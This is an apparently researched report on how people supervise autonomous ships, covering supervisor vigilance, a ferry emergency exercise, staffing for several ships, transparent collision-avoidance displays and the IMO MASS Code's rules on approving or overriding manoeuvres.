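A centre may still need seafarers, even though gamers and navigators performed similarly. Steering a small ferry by joystick past two boats gave navigators no chance to use most of what they know, such as how a loaded ship behaves in wind or what an unusual signal means. In *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023), gamers found some ways of interacting with the displays particularly hard.

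### Boredom, awareness and skill

People who say that humans are poor supervisors often group several problems together. Boredom can reduce vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events. Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, a correct picture of what is going on, even when they are busy and interested. They lose skill more slowly, through the lack of practice described earlier.

These problems need different remedies. A break or a more varied task may help a bored supervisor within minutes. A supervisor who has lost track of the traffic needs time and good information to work out where the ships are and what they are doing. Lost skill comes back only with practice, so an alarm can't restore it during an emergency.

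The IMO defines situational awareness in terms of perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Failures of situational awareness are common on ordinary ships too. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath cites earlier research that linked 71% of the human errors in accident reports to problems with situation awareness. The most frequent problem was failing to perceive something. The 71% figure may be somewhat inflated, because investigators assign causes after the event, when it is easy to see what the crew should have noticed.

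The canal experiment tested boredom most directly. Cheng and colleagues chose monitoring times of 5 and 30 minutes because earlier psychology research suggested that people stay vigilant for about five minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. Monitoring time had no significant effect on how quickly participants took control, but it did affect their distance from the other boats and whether they had a plan.

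Surprisingly, participants who had watched for longer were more likely to keep a good distance from both boats after taking control. With 20 seconds available, half of those who had watched for 30 minutes did so, compared with none of those who had watched for 5. With 60 seconds, the shares were 33% and 25%. The longer wait may have given people time to learn how the boats moved, or the difference may be due to chance, since the researchers ran 25 significance tests and about one would come out positive even if no factor mattered.

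Boredom may still be harmful. Thirty minutes is short compared with a four-hour watch, let alone the two-hundredth such watch in a row. Volunteers in an experiment also expect something to happen, unlike a supervisor whose ships have had no trouble for months.

The evidence on situation awareness is indirect because it comes from interviews, in which participants said whether they had noticed the danger in advance. None of the five factors had a significant effect on their answers. Cheng and colleagues want more objective data for this measure, since people may misremember what they noticed before a collision.

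Neither the canal experiment nor the masters' survey measured loss of skill. Comparing gamers with navigators shows whether existing skills carry over to a new job, but not whether they fade in it. To measure fading, researchers would have to test the same supervisors when they start at a centre and again after a year or two of mostly watching.

Cheng and colleagues suggest giving supervisors suitable activities to keep them attentive, as some research on automated cars recommends. Supervising more ships might also keep them attentive, but it raises their workload when something goes wrong. How busy supervisors are when all is quiet is a poor guide to how busy they will be in an emergency.

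### A man-overboard exercise in Stockholm

Avoiding a collision may take a supervisor a few minutes. Other emergencies last much longer, as an exercise on the passenger ferry MF Estelle showed. The ferry carries up to 24 passengers across a canal in central Stockholm. It navigates and docks automatically, normally with one operator on board. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) used the exercise to test what might happen without that operator.

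They built a makeshift remote operations centre on the ferry's own bridge by covering the windows. One operator worked there with camera pictures, a chart and the thruster controls. Three members of the Stockholm Fire Department played themselves, and researchers played the passengers. The exercise ran through three emergencies in a row:

1. A dummy in a life vest fell overboard in the middle of the crossing. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby, while a passenger threw a lifebuoy and kept the dummy in sight. Divers then recovered it, with the ferry about 50 metres away.
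2. A simulated fire broke out in the battery space. The fire suppression system went off, simulated smoke reached the passenger deck, and the operator guided the passengers onto a rescue craft.
3. The operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards a nearby object. The operator anchored it remotely, and the fire crew took it in tow and tried to steer it to a dock.

The researchers did not report how long each step took. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would normally need about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or up to 45 if its crew was busy elsewhere. Until it arrived, a person in the water could get help only from the ferry, its passengers and the operator ashore.

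An operator ashore can keep the ferry in position and call for help, but cannot pull anyone out of the water. The company's procedure relies on a rescue sling and boom, and the operator thought a ladder would be more realistic, but either method needs somebody at the scene. In the exercise a passenger threw the lifebuoy, which would not be possible if the only passenger on board fell in.

The researchers assumed that the operator could start the fire suppression system below deck from shore, which is not possible on the real ferry. They also assumed that the operator had an accurate passenger count, could track the person in the water and could drop the anchor remotely. The assumption about the anchor matters most, because the operator used it just after losing control of the ferry. A real connection failure might disable the anchor command too, unless it travelled over a separate link.

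MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, considers a total loss of connection a critical risk for remotely operated inland ships. In its view, a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Without either, a supervisor ashore, however quick, cannot take over until the connection returns, and there is no limit on how long that could take.

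The firefighters normally ask the crew where things are and how they work, and they worried about losing that knowledge. One of them doubted that everybody would be comfortable operating a computer screen, even with instructions. They also had to jump onto a ledge and open a gate to get on board. Costa and colleagues recommend simple, physical emergency controls that look the same on every autonomous ferry.

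The operator felt calmer than in ordinary safety drills on board and thought the distance from the emergency might help with clear thinking, but the distance could also make an emergency feel like a video game. At the busiest moments, the operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, and described this as "too many external links". The operator had only one small ferry to supervise, in good weather, and had been briefed on what was about to happen.

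### One supervisor, several ships

Companies want each shore crew to supervise several ships because much of the saving comes from doing so. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes how this is supposed to work in the SEAMLESS research project. The crew normally sees only the most important information about each ship. When a ship needs help, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes responsibility for some of them. Current practice is more cautious. The electric cargo vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, had two people on board in July 2026 while it awaited final approval.

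Whether one supervisor is enough depends on how often alerts overlap. Suppose a supervisor has N ships, each ship raises λ alerts per hour at random, and each alert takes up the supervisor for τ hours. The probability that at least one other ship raises an alert during that time is

P = 1 − e^(−(N − 1)λτ)

The table uses the invented alert rates from the earlier comparison of thresholds and assumes that each alert takes 15 minutes.

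| Ships per supervisor | 10.9 alerts per 1,000 hours per ship | 101 alerts per 1,000 hours per ship |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 20% |

With three ships and a good monitor, about one alert in 180 would overlap with another, compared with one in five with ten ships and a sensitive monitor. False alerts are therefore a staffing problem as well as a nuisance, because they also occupy the supervisor.

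But the formula assumes ships get into trouble independently, and ships under one supervisor often won't. They may sail the same route, use the same satellites and shore connection, and run the same software. A fog bank, interference with satellite positioning or a faulty update can affect all of them within minutes. If one alert in 20 has a shared cause, at least 5% of alerts will overlap, ten times as many as the formula gives for three ships at the lower alert rate.

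Suppose three ships raise an alert together, and the supervisor needs 80 seconds to understand each one and give a command. The ships get their commands after 80, 160 and 240 seconds. If each ship has a time budget of four and a half minutes, the supervisor can just handle all three. If the budget is two minutes, they can handle only one. In general, one person can handle at most B/h ships, rounded down, where B is the time budget and h is the time the supervisor needs for each ship. This limit is optimistic because it assumes that the supervisor handles the most urgent ship first and can forget each ship after a single command. If they have to steer each ship clear by hand, h could be several minutes.

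Attention also narrows under stress. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), eight experienced navigators supervised three simulated cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord. Four of the navigators now worked as traffic operators ashore. The researchers recorded where the navigators looked and got usable data from six. Five of the six spent, on average, over two-thirds of the time looking at the map, which showed all three ships. The sixth looked slightly more at the video from the ships.

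Then one ship came onto a collision course with a leisure boat. Five of the six participants fixed their gaze on the area around those two vessels, and all four with usable data at that stage shifted their gaze towards the video. The map showed the leisure boat, but the onboard camera view did not. About a minute after this episode in the scenario, another of the three ships hit the quay at 10 knots without slowing down. The participants were watching a 12-minute recording and could only say what they would have done, so the study cannot show how many accidents they would have prevented. It does show how easily one ship's problem can draw attention away from the others. Kaarstad and colleagues likewise found a higher workload with three ships than with one.

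Passing a ship to another crew helps only if that crew is free and has time to catch up. Its members have not been watching the ship, so they start without knowing the situation, like a master called from a cabin. A centre might have four supervisors with three ships each, and plan for any of them to help the others. If bad weather causes alerts on six of the twelve ships at once, two ships have to wait, even if each supervisor handles one perfectly. An emergency like the one in Stockholm could occupy a supervisor for 45 minutes or more, and somebody else would have to watch their other ships during that time.

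A plan that is safe for each ship separately can be unsafe for the centre supervising them all. IMO wants the record with each ship's safety certificate to include a summary of how tasks are allocated and a list of the approved centres. An initial survey should test the ship's functions and its connection to those centres. Testing one ship at a time would not reveal a shortage of supervisors. The centres have their own certificates and surveys, which an authority could use to check what happens when several ships raise alerts in the same minute.

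The number of ships per supervisor can also vary. One person might reasonably watch three ships in open water, where a ship can slow down and wait, but only one approaching a harbour, where the supervisor may have just a minute or two to take over. A company could stagger arrivals so that no supervisor has two ships entering port at once, and call in extra staff when the forecast is poor. It would lose some of the savings from having each person watch several ships, but mainly during the hours when a single supervisor is least likely to cope.

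## Displays that show what the ship intends and why

After an alert, the supervisor has to find out what the ship is already doing about the problem before deciding whether to step in. How long this takes depends partly on the screen. An interface is transparent to the extent that it shows what the navigation system perceives, concludes and plans. To judge a manoeuvre, a supervisor needs to know:

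- which objects the system has detected
- how it classifies the encounter
- which collision rule it applies
- what the ship will do, and when
- what the system expects other vessels to do

An officer watching another ship has to infer from its movements what it intends to do and why. Supervisors should not have to do the same with their own ship, because its navigation system already holds most of this information. The hard part is choosing what to show, since a screen that shows everything takes longer to read.

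### A crossing with only the planned track

In the earlier crossing example, the container ship must give way to another ship on its starboard side. Both are doing 12 knots, and they will collide in about 14 minutes if neither acts. Suppose the supervisor's chart shows only the next two minutes of the planned track, which runs straight ahead.

The chart looks the same in three different cases. The system may not have detected the other ship. It may have detected it but misclassified the encounter, and so be treating the container ship as the stand-on ship. Or it may plan to turn in three minutes, just beyond the stretch of track shown on the chart. In the first two cases, no turn is coming. In the third, the supervisor can wait, because a 30-degree turn to starboard in three minutes would still take the ship behind the other at a distance of 0.8 nautical miles, compared with about one mile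 if it turned now.

A planned track with turns can also mislead people. In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) tested how well navigators manage with only the planned route. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, acted as supervisors of eight ships. When a ship signalled for help, they went to a simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. An electronic chart showed the proposed route, which the ship would follow unless they intervened. Four of the eight routes were worse than they needed to be, though none led to a collision.

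In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The proposed route passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other. To the students, it looked like a plan to turn to port and pass ahead of both. Five of the seven said the system's reasoning was much harder to follow when it involved more than one ship. Two said none of the suggestions had been misleading.

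All seven wanted to run the situation forward to see how the manoeuvre would end. Four asked for the collision rule behind each suggestion, and three wanted to know which ships the system had considered. These requests match the gaps in the crossing example quite closely, though people don't always perform better with the displays they ask for.

### Adding the reasons

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a display that reveals the reasons in layers. They started from a simple model of information processing, in which a system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and carries it out. Their layers run backwards through this model. They argue that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and only then how it reached its decision. To find out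 what information supervisors need, the group observed and interviewed 11 navigators, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that brings the project together.

Their published example is a head-on encounter. Applied to the crossing, the layers would look roughly like this:

1. **Decision.** The planned track for the next 18 minutes bends 30 degrees to starboard. A label beside the ship reads "GW", for give way, and a panel lists the current and next actions, including speed.
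2. **Analysis.** The ship on a collision course turns red, with labels for a crossing encounter and a motor vessel. Any other ship that matters for the manoeuvre turns orange. Marks around the container ship show where it has room to go in the next six minutes.
3. **Acquisition.** Every other object that the system has detected gets a green circle and a type, and a panel shows the state of the sensors.

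The decision layer already helps the supervisor interpret the straight track. A "stand on" label would suggest that the system has misclassified the encounter, while "give way" with a turn marked three minutes ahead would mean the supervisor can wait. If there is no label, the system may not have detected the other ship, which the supervisor can check in the other layers.

The display should also show how the system predicts the other ship will move. The planned passing distance of one mile assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed. If it slowed to 6 knots just after the container ship turned, the distance would fall to about 0.3 miles. If the screen marked the other ship's predicted positions at intervals of a few minutes, a supervisor who knows that it is a ferry and always slows down here for its harbour could spot the problem immediately. If the screen showed only the container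 ship's track, the supervisor would have to guess what prediction the software had used.

Supervisors may also want to know why the system rejected an alternative. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) propose generating contrastive explanations of why the system chose one manoeuvre rather than another. They aim these at supervisors with a nautical background and want them to be selective, because the full causal logic of a manoeuvre is hard to convey. In the crossing, a 30-degree turn to port would give the same passing distance as the turn to starboard, but it would take the container ship across the other ship's bow, which the collision regulations require a give-way ship to avoid if it can. A supervisor who sees only the two distances has no reason to prefer either turn, so "port turn crosses ahead" would be a useful explanation.

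The table shows which errors each kind of information could expose in this encounter.

| Information on the screen | Error it could expose | What the supervisor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Planned track with times | The turn comes too late or leads into danger | The new course runs over a shoal |
| Type of encounter and rule | The system has confused crossing with overtaking | The label reads "stand on", but the other ship is on the starboard bow |
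| Expected movement of others | The system has made a wrong assumption | The ferry's predicted path runs past its own harbour |
| Detected objects | The system has missed or mislabelled something | A boat in the camera picture has no marker |
| State of the sensors | The system is using old or missing data | The last camera picture is 40 seconds old |

### Noticing a vessel that is not there

A missed vessel is the most dangerous error in the table and probably the hardest to spot, because the supervisor has to notice that a marker is missing. For example, a small wooden fishing boat may lie two miles away, directly on the container ship's new course. If radar has not picked it up and it has no AIS transmitter, it will not appear on the chart, which shows only what the system has detected. The planned track will then look safe, and further explanations of the turn will make it look safer.

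The supervisor can catch this error only by comparing the system's list of objects with another source. On a bridge, that could be the view from the window, but ashore it has to be the camera picture or the raw radar image. If the display puts a thin outline around every detected vessel in the camera picture, a boat without an outline stands out. If detected vessels are marked only on a separate chart, the supervisor has to match the chart to the camera picture vessel by vessel, and may not do it under pressure.

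An outline can also have a wrong or incomplete label. In the example of the anchored boat with a diving flag, the system has detected the boat and will pass it at 100 metres. The label "small boat, anchored" is correct but incomplete. A supervisor who can see the flag and knows what it means can tell from the label that the system has not taken the flag into account. A general message such as "all hazards tracked" would hide this omission.

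Transparency helps most when the supervisor has information that the system lacks, because a display can reveal what the system has missed. If neither has detected a fishing boat, even the best display will not help.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

To test their layers, van de Merwe's group first developed 70 traffic situations and had independent navigators check how realistic they were. The experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), used 16 situations at two levels of complexity. In the complex situations, obstacles ruled out some of the ship's possible manoeuvres. The researchers asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision avoidance system at four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions,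 planned actions, reasoning and input data.

| Outcome | Effect of more transparency | Effect of complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the decision and plan | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

Complex traffic normally made it harder to understand the system's reasoning (comprehension, the middle level of situation awareness), but transparency cancelled out this effect. This is the most encouraging result because the display helped in the situations where supervisors are most likely to need it.

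The longer reading time matters more on ships where there is less time to act. If the reasoning takes an extra ten seconds to read, the delay is trivial in a crossing with 14 minutes to go, but it would take up half of the shorter time budget of 20 seconds in the canal experiment described earlier. The group warns developers to be careful about using these principles where time is critical.

Somewhat surprisingly, workload didn't rise even though there was more to read. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, an earlier review by members of the same group that covered 17 articles, describes one experiment in which transparency increased workload, apparently because the display added a lot of text. In another, people looked at the display for longer when it contained more symbols. Other studies found no change in workload or a reduction. Workload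 may depend on whether the extra information replaces mental effort, such as working out which ship the system is avoiding, or just adds sentences to read.

The experiment tested whether navigators understood the system, not whether they could catch its mistakes. A navigator could score well by correctly reporting that the system intends to turn to starboard for the red ship, even if a competent officer would never have made that turn. The group also left bad weather and technical failures out of its traffic situations.

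### When more information did not help

Results from a simulator are less favourable. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025), Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including Van de Merwe, had nautical students and licensed navigators use displays with added labels, diagrams and simulations. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulation to ask participants what was going on. Participants preferred the additions that helped them predict what would happen next, which fits the earlier students' wish to run the situation forward. But the additions did not improve situation awareness uniformly across its three levels, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

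A simulated future might make supervisors passive because it does part of their job. Without it, a navigator has to work out where the ships will be in ten minutes, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit. An animation in which the ships pass safely removes the need to do this. It is also based on the system's assumptions, so it would show the ferry sailing past its harbour, as the software expects. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking supervisors to predict the outcome before they see the animation.

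Another way to help people judge advice is to show how confident the system is. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tried this in a simplified collision avoidance task on a computer. They wanted to correct a mismatch between people's willingness to follow an aid and how often it was right. In an earlier study led by Wickens, students had followed only 71% of the recommendations from an aid that was right 87% of the time. The ships passed more than twice as far apart when the students followed its advice.

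The new aid also recommended turning left or right, and was wrong in four of the 32 trials that needed a turn. Participants knew that it made mistakes, but not how many. Someone who always followed it would choose the better direction 28 times, while someone who followed 71% of its advice, unable to tell good advice from bad, would choose it only about 21 times. A useful display would therefore help people identify the bad recommendations, not just change how often they follow the aid.

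The confidence figure reflected how difficult each trial was, but it neither led people to follow the aid more often nor made their manoeuvres safer. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report further analyses using the same methods, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. They found that people followed the aid less on difficult problems because the aid made more mistakes there and people trusted it less.

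The same paper describes an experiment in which 72 psychology students learned beforehand that the aid based its advice on passing distance, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the collision regulations. These students followed the aid more and performed better than those in the earlier study. The explanation may have helped, but the researchers had also changed the aid. The earlier version ignored the collision regulations, while the new one favoured right turns. Students in the earlier study had already followed advice to turn right 89% of the time, compared with 63% for advice to turn left. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the aid more often recommending what people wanted to do anyway.

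### What could reconcile the results

The 34 navigators had to understand a system, while the students in Pharmer and colleagues' task had to decide whether to follow one. Understanding seems easier to improve than those decisions. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, found a similar split in a review of 25 papers on self-driving cars. Explanations significantly improved understanding in every paper that tested it, but their positive effect on trust was not always significant. Trust is also a poor guide to behaviour, as it was only weakly related to how often people followed the aid in both of Pharmer and colleagues' experiments.

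The displays also gave people different kinds of information. A navigator can check "Crossing, give way, red ship" against the radar picture, but can't do the same with "Confidence 70%", which does not show whether the doubt concerns the other ship's speed, its type, the depth of the water or which manoeuvre would be better. In the crossing, a more useful warning would be that the ferry may slow to 6 knots, which would reduce the passing distance from one mile to 0.3. The supervisor could then radio the ferry or make a larger turn.

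A confidence figure would be even less useful in an unfamiliar situation, because the software may be wrong about something outside its training data and still report high confidence, as with the wreckage it labels a buoy. The supervisor would then see a high figure when they most need a warning.

The participants also differed. A licensed navigator can recognise a strange classification, but a psychology student who has just learned two collision rules usually can't. Explanations may mainly help people who know enough to disagree with them, which would be another reason to keep seafarers in remote operations centres.

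No published experiment appears to have tested licensed navigators under time pressure with an autonomous ship that is sometimes wrong, both with and without each layer. The existing evidence supports transparency as a way to help people understand a manoeuvre, but the evidence that they then make the right decision about it is much weaker.

### Five operators and a diving flag

The study by Christensen and colleagues is the most relevant to unfamiliar hazards, but also the smallest. During the five trial runs with their research boat, they observed how operators ashore used the display and interviewed them afterwards. The five participants were all connected to the project. Two had experience with boats, and none had driven one remotely. Each imagined being a captain responsible for ten ferries. They knew that an unusual situation would come up and that they should take over and bring the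 boat to the nearest dock, but they didn't know that the hazard would be a diving flag on a buoy.

All five participants identified the hazard to some extent and reached the dock safely. They all thought the system was more useful than no guidance, although none of them tried the task without it. Because they were instructed to take over, the study did not test whether they would have recognised the need themselves.

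The upper screen showed the camera picture, an alert banner and the language model's explanation. The lower one showed a map with the boat's past and predicted path, the place where the system had detected the hazard and the time since then. The interviews showed that participants who concentrated on the camera picture often missed the information on the map, and those who used the map paid less attention to the camera picture. Several were unsure whether the boat was already steering away from the flag or the system was only suggesting that it should.

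Christensen and colleagues draw these conclusions for future displays:

- Show at all times whether the ship or the operator is in control, and announce every change clearly.
- Mark the hazard in the camera picture, with its distance and direction, and draw the ship's path there too.
- Show when the system first detected the hazard and when it last saw it, and keep tracking it.
- Keep the text short and close to the object it describes, with more detail on request.
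- Keep the map for the wider picture.

A rough calculation supports the recommendation about text. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the model's explanation was nearly 50 words long. At 240 words a minute, an operator needs about 12 seconds to read it, during which a ship at 12 knots travels about 75 metres. Some participants dealt with this by ignoring the text. However, the study did not compare long and short explanations, so the benefit of shorter ones is plausible but unproven.

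The time of the last sighting is important because a marker can be out of date. If a swimmer disappears from the camera's view behind a wave for 20 seconds and the marker stays where it was, the display shows an old position as if it were current. With "last seen 20 s ago" beside the marker, the operator knows to search for the swimmer.

### Explanations that sound right

A language model can write a sensible-sounding explanation for a scene it has misunderstood. Christensen and colleagues looked separately at the worst quarter of the descriptions that models wrote in their harbour tests. This group included nearly 64% of the descriptions of diving flags, compared with about 1% of those of fires. On a scale from 0 to 1, the descriptions in the group averaged 0.33 for the recommended action, about twice their average of 0.16 for recognising the hazard.

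Such a text can be more dangerous than an obvious error. If the screen reads "Harbour traffic, proceed slowly, keep clear of the buoy", a supervisor will find nothing to object to and may conclude that the system understands the scene, when it has mistaken the diving flag for part of a harmless buoy.

The text may not match the ship's movement either. Christensen and colleagues' model writes its explanation and chooses a path number in the same answer, but only the number steers the boat. Their tests showed that a model can recommend a wide berth and still choose a poor path. The screen should therefore show the path the ship is following, and conventional software should use the ship's sensor data to calculate the distance to the hazard. If the text says the ship will give the hazard a wide berth and the screen shows a distance of 15 metres, the supervisor can see the contradiction.

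The display is also easier to check when each statement refers to something the supervisor can see. If it draws a box around the flag and labels it "buoy", the supervisor can check the label at a glance, whereas "keep clear" gives them nothing to check. Even a wrong label, if it is in the right place, is more useful than a paragraph of good advice because the supervisor can see the mistake.

### What the MASS Code asks for

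The Code's rules on transparency are broad. Under section 9.2, designers should use a human-centred approach throughout a system's life, taking into account the expected users' competence, tasks and working environment. A display for a master mariner overseeing one ship might therefore differ from one for a former gamer overseeing three ferries. Section 9.13, a single sentence, calls for transparency in the design "for systems operations and decision-making processes" but does not mention screens.

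Section 10.4 is more demanding. Software should be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", for all of its decision-making processes, so that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The section also mentions auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Much of this is about training and paperwork, which a supervisor can study before a watch but not during an alert.

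It is unclear how a large neural network could fully satisfy section 10.4. A vision-language model's written reasons are another output of the model, not a record of how it reached its choice. IMO does not define "explainable", so authorities will have to decide whether plausible text is enough. A reasonable test would be whether supervisors who read the explanation detect more of the system's errors than those who don't.

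Other parts of the Code are closer to screen design. Section 10.7 calls for "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information", along with timely indicators of how each task is going. Under section 16.4.2, the navigation system should make the information it has obtained and all of its analysis accessible "as necessary". This seems to allow the layered approach, with some of the analysis available on request. Chapter 18 calls for a clear indication, on the ship and ashore, of where control currently lies, which matches one of the main findings from the five operators.

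These provisions do not specify how long a supervisor should need to understand the display, or what share of errors the supervisor should catch. However, Section 9.12.2 calls for remote operators to take an active part in validating the system in realistic cases before certification. An authority could ask for both figures as part of that validation, and could require some of the cases to include wrong labels and missed vessels.

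### A minimal screen for an unfamiliar hazard

Van de Merwe and colleagues' layered design shows the system's decision first, which makes sense for an ordinary crossing. But with an unfamiliar hazard, the most likely error is that the system has failed to recognise the hazard. The display should therefore show from the start what the system has detected and how it has labelled it. The collision rule can usually come later, since there may be no rule that covers the situation.

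Suppose a ship is approaching the anchored dive boat at 6 knots and is 600 metres away. Its monitor has flagged the scene as unusual, and the ship has slowed down as its fallback manoeuvre. At this speed it will reach the boat in a little over three minutes. If it needs about 70 seconds to get clear, the supervisor has two minutes to act. The screen could look like this:

| Place on the screen | Content | Question it answers |
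|---|---|---|
| Banner, always visible | "Ship in control. Fallback: 6 knots" | Who is steering, and what is the ship doing? |
| Camera picture, box around the boat | "Small boat, anchored. 600 m. Seen now" | Has the system detected the right object? |
| Camera picture, box around the flag | "Not recognised" | What caused the alert? |
| Camera picture, line on the water | The ship's path, with a mark for each minute | Where will the ship go, and when? |
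| Below the picture | "Path assumes nobody in the water" | What could make this path dangerous? |
| Timer | "Act within 2:00" | How long is there to decide? |
| Small chart in the corner | Depths, other vessels and their expected movements | Is there room to go elsewhere? |

This is 24 words, about half the length of the explanation from the trial run. Thin outlines would also mark every other detected object in the camera picture, so that any object the system missed stands out. The rule applied, the state of working sensors and the rejected alternatives would be one click away. A failed sensor would appear on the main screen, because it affects how much the supervisor can rely on everything else.

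The software can show the line about people in the water without understanding the flag, because developers can attach a standard assumption to each type of object in advance. For a small anchored boat, the assumption could be that everyone is on board, and for a moored barge, that nothing extends from it under the water. The supervisor then compares the assumption with the picture. A supervisor who knows what the flag means will see at once that some people are probably in the water, and one who doesn't will at least have a reason to radio the dive boat and ask.

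A monitor that compares whole scenes may be unable to identify which object is unusual. The screen should then show "unusual scene, cause unknown" instead of a box around the most likely candidate, because a misplaced box would draw attention away from the real hazard. The timer can also mislead, because it depends on the distance to the boat and a diver could surface much closer to the ship. Designers should calculate it for the nearest place where someone might reasonably be.

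Some of this information has to stay on the screen when there is no alert. If the software mistakes the diving flag for a buoy, the monitor may never raise an alert, and a display that gives explanations only after an alert would show nothing unusual. With permanent labels, a supervisor who happens to look at the picture could notice the word "buoy" beside a diving flag. But the labels add clutter in a busy harbour, where a hundred moored boats might each have one. The display could reduce this by labelling only objects near the ship's path and showing the rest as plain outlines.

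Nobody has tested this screen. A fair test would show navigators the same harbour scenes with correct and incorrect labels, in random order and with the timer running. The testers would count how often the navigators stopped a dangerous manoeuvre and how often they interrupted a safe one. If the extra information helped navigators stop more dangerous manoeuvres only by making them suspicious of everything, the screen would need more work.

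## Approving, vetoing and overriding a manoeuvre

A supervisor who understands what the ship plans to do still has to decide whether to allow it. How much that decision can achieve depends on what the ship does in the meantime. Designers can choose between three arrangements:

- **Approval.** The ship proposes a manoeuvre and carries it out only if the supervisor agrees.
- **Veto.** The ship announces a manoeuvre, waits for a set time and then goes ahead unless the supervisor objects.
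- **Override.** The ship starts the manoeuvre at once, and the supervisor can take control at any point.

### If the supervisor does not answer, or answers wrongly

| Supervisor | Approval | Veto | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | A good manoeuvre starts late | A bad manoeuvre may start before the supervisor objects | A bad manoeuvre is already under way |
| Absent | The ship never manoeuvres, unless it has a fallback | The ship manoeuvres alone after the wait | The ship manoeuvres alone at once |
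| Mistakes a good manoeuvre for a bad one | The ship keeps its old course | The ship keeps its old course | The supervisor interrupts the manoeuvre halfway |
| Mistakes a bad manoeuvre for a good one | The supervisor approves it | It goes ahead | It continues |

If the operator doesn't respond, a ship that needs approval does not carry out the manoeuvre, whereas a ship under a veto or override arrangement does. Requiring approval stops the ship from doing anything new without a person's consent, but it isn't always the most cautious choice. A ship at 12 knots travels 370 metres a minute while it waits, and if its present course leads to a collision, an unanswered request is as dangerous as a bad manoeuvre.

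A refusal has the same weakness, because a supervisor can reject a manoeuvre without choosing another. In the earlier crossing example, a supervisor who rejects the container ship's turn and does nothing else leaves the ship on a collision course. *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* (2024) recommends making the system's decision transparent and alternative decisions easy to carry out. A screen could therefore offer "slow down", "turn later" and "steer by hand" beside "reject". The software that Christensen and colleagues tested already generates up to 15 numbered paths, so a supervisor could in principle choose a different one with a single press.

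### A turn planned minutes ahead

Approval works best when there is time to spare. In the crossing example, the 30-degree turn to starboard gives a passing distance of about one nautical mile if the ship starts it now, but only 0.3 miles if it starts ten minutes later. Each minute of waiting reduces that distance by about 0.07 miles. If the company wants the ships to pass at least half a mile apart, the turn has to start within about seven minutes.

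The supervisor should not get all seven minutes, because a give-way ship has to act early. A deadline of three or four minutes would be more reasonable. The ship also needs an instruction for what to do if the supervisor doesn't answer in time. It could then make the turn anyway, which would change the arrangement from approval to veto.

An approval can also go out of date. Wärtsilä, a Finnish marine technology company, makes a system that suggests changes of course or speed to an officer, who decides whether to follow them. The system calculates its suggestions as if other ships will keep their course and speed, and revises them as the traffic changes. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, tested the system with 19 Swedish navigators, seven of whom were still students. The navigators sailed three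 simulated traffic scenarios, some with the suggestions and some without.

Each scenario had three ships with participants on their bridges. When one of these ships altered course, the system's assumption about it no longer held, and the other two ships could get new suggestions. The navigators regarded the system as an adviser that helped them visualise how a situation might unfold, which most navigators find difficult. This modest role suits a system whose advice may change within a minute. The evidence comes from group interviews, so it shows what navigators thought of the suggestions, not whether they made better decisions. Fifteen of the 19 had a positive attitude to such support beforehand, and none had a negative one.

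An approval should apply only to the situation the supervisor saw. Suppose the supervisor approves a turn that will start in three minutes, and a nearby ship then slows to 6 knots. The system should cancel the approval and ask again, because the ships will pass much closer than the screen showed. But if every small change cancelled the approval, the supervisor would get a stream of requests and might start to accept them without looking. A designer could set a tolerance, such as asking again only if the predicted passing distance falls by more than a fifth.

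### Changes to the voyage plan

IMO clearly chooses approval for changes to the voyage plan. Under paragraph 16.4.1.1 of the MASS Code, the navigation system should not be able to modify the plan unless the master has approved the change and verified that it is correct. So if the supervisor at the screen is not the master, a second person has to study the change. This is practical for a decision to divert to another port, which may allow an hour or more for discussion.

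Avoiding another ship is less clear-cut. Under section 16.4.4, the ship should follow its route within predefined limits, and the system should alert the master if conditions require it to deviate from the plan. Suppose the container ship may go up to half a mile to either side of its track. After a 30-degree turn, it moves 0.1 miles further from the track every minute, so it reaches the limit after five minutes, about six minutes before it passes closest to the other vessel.

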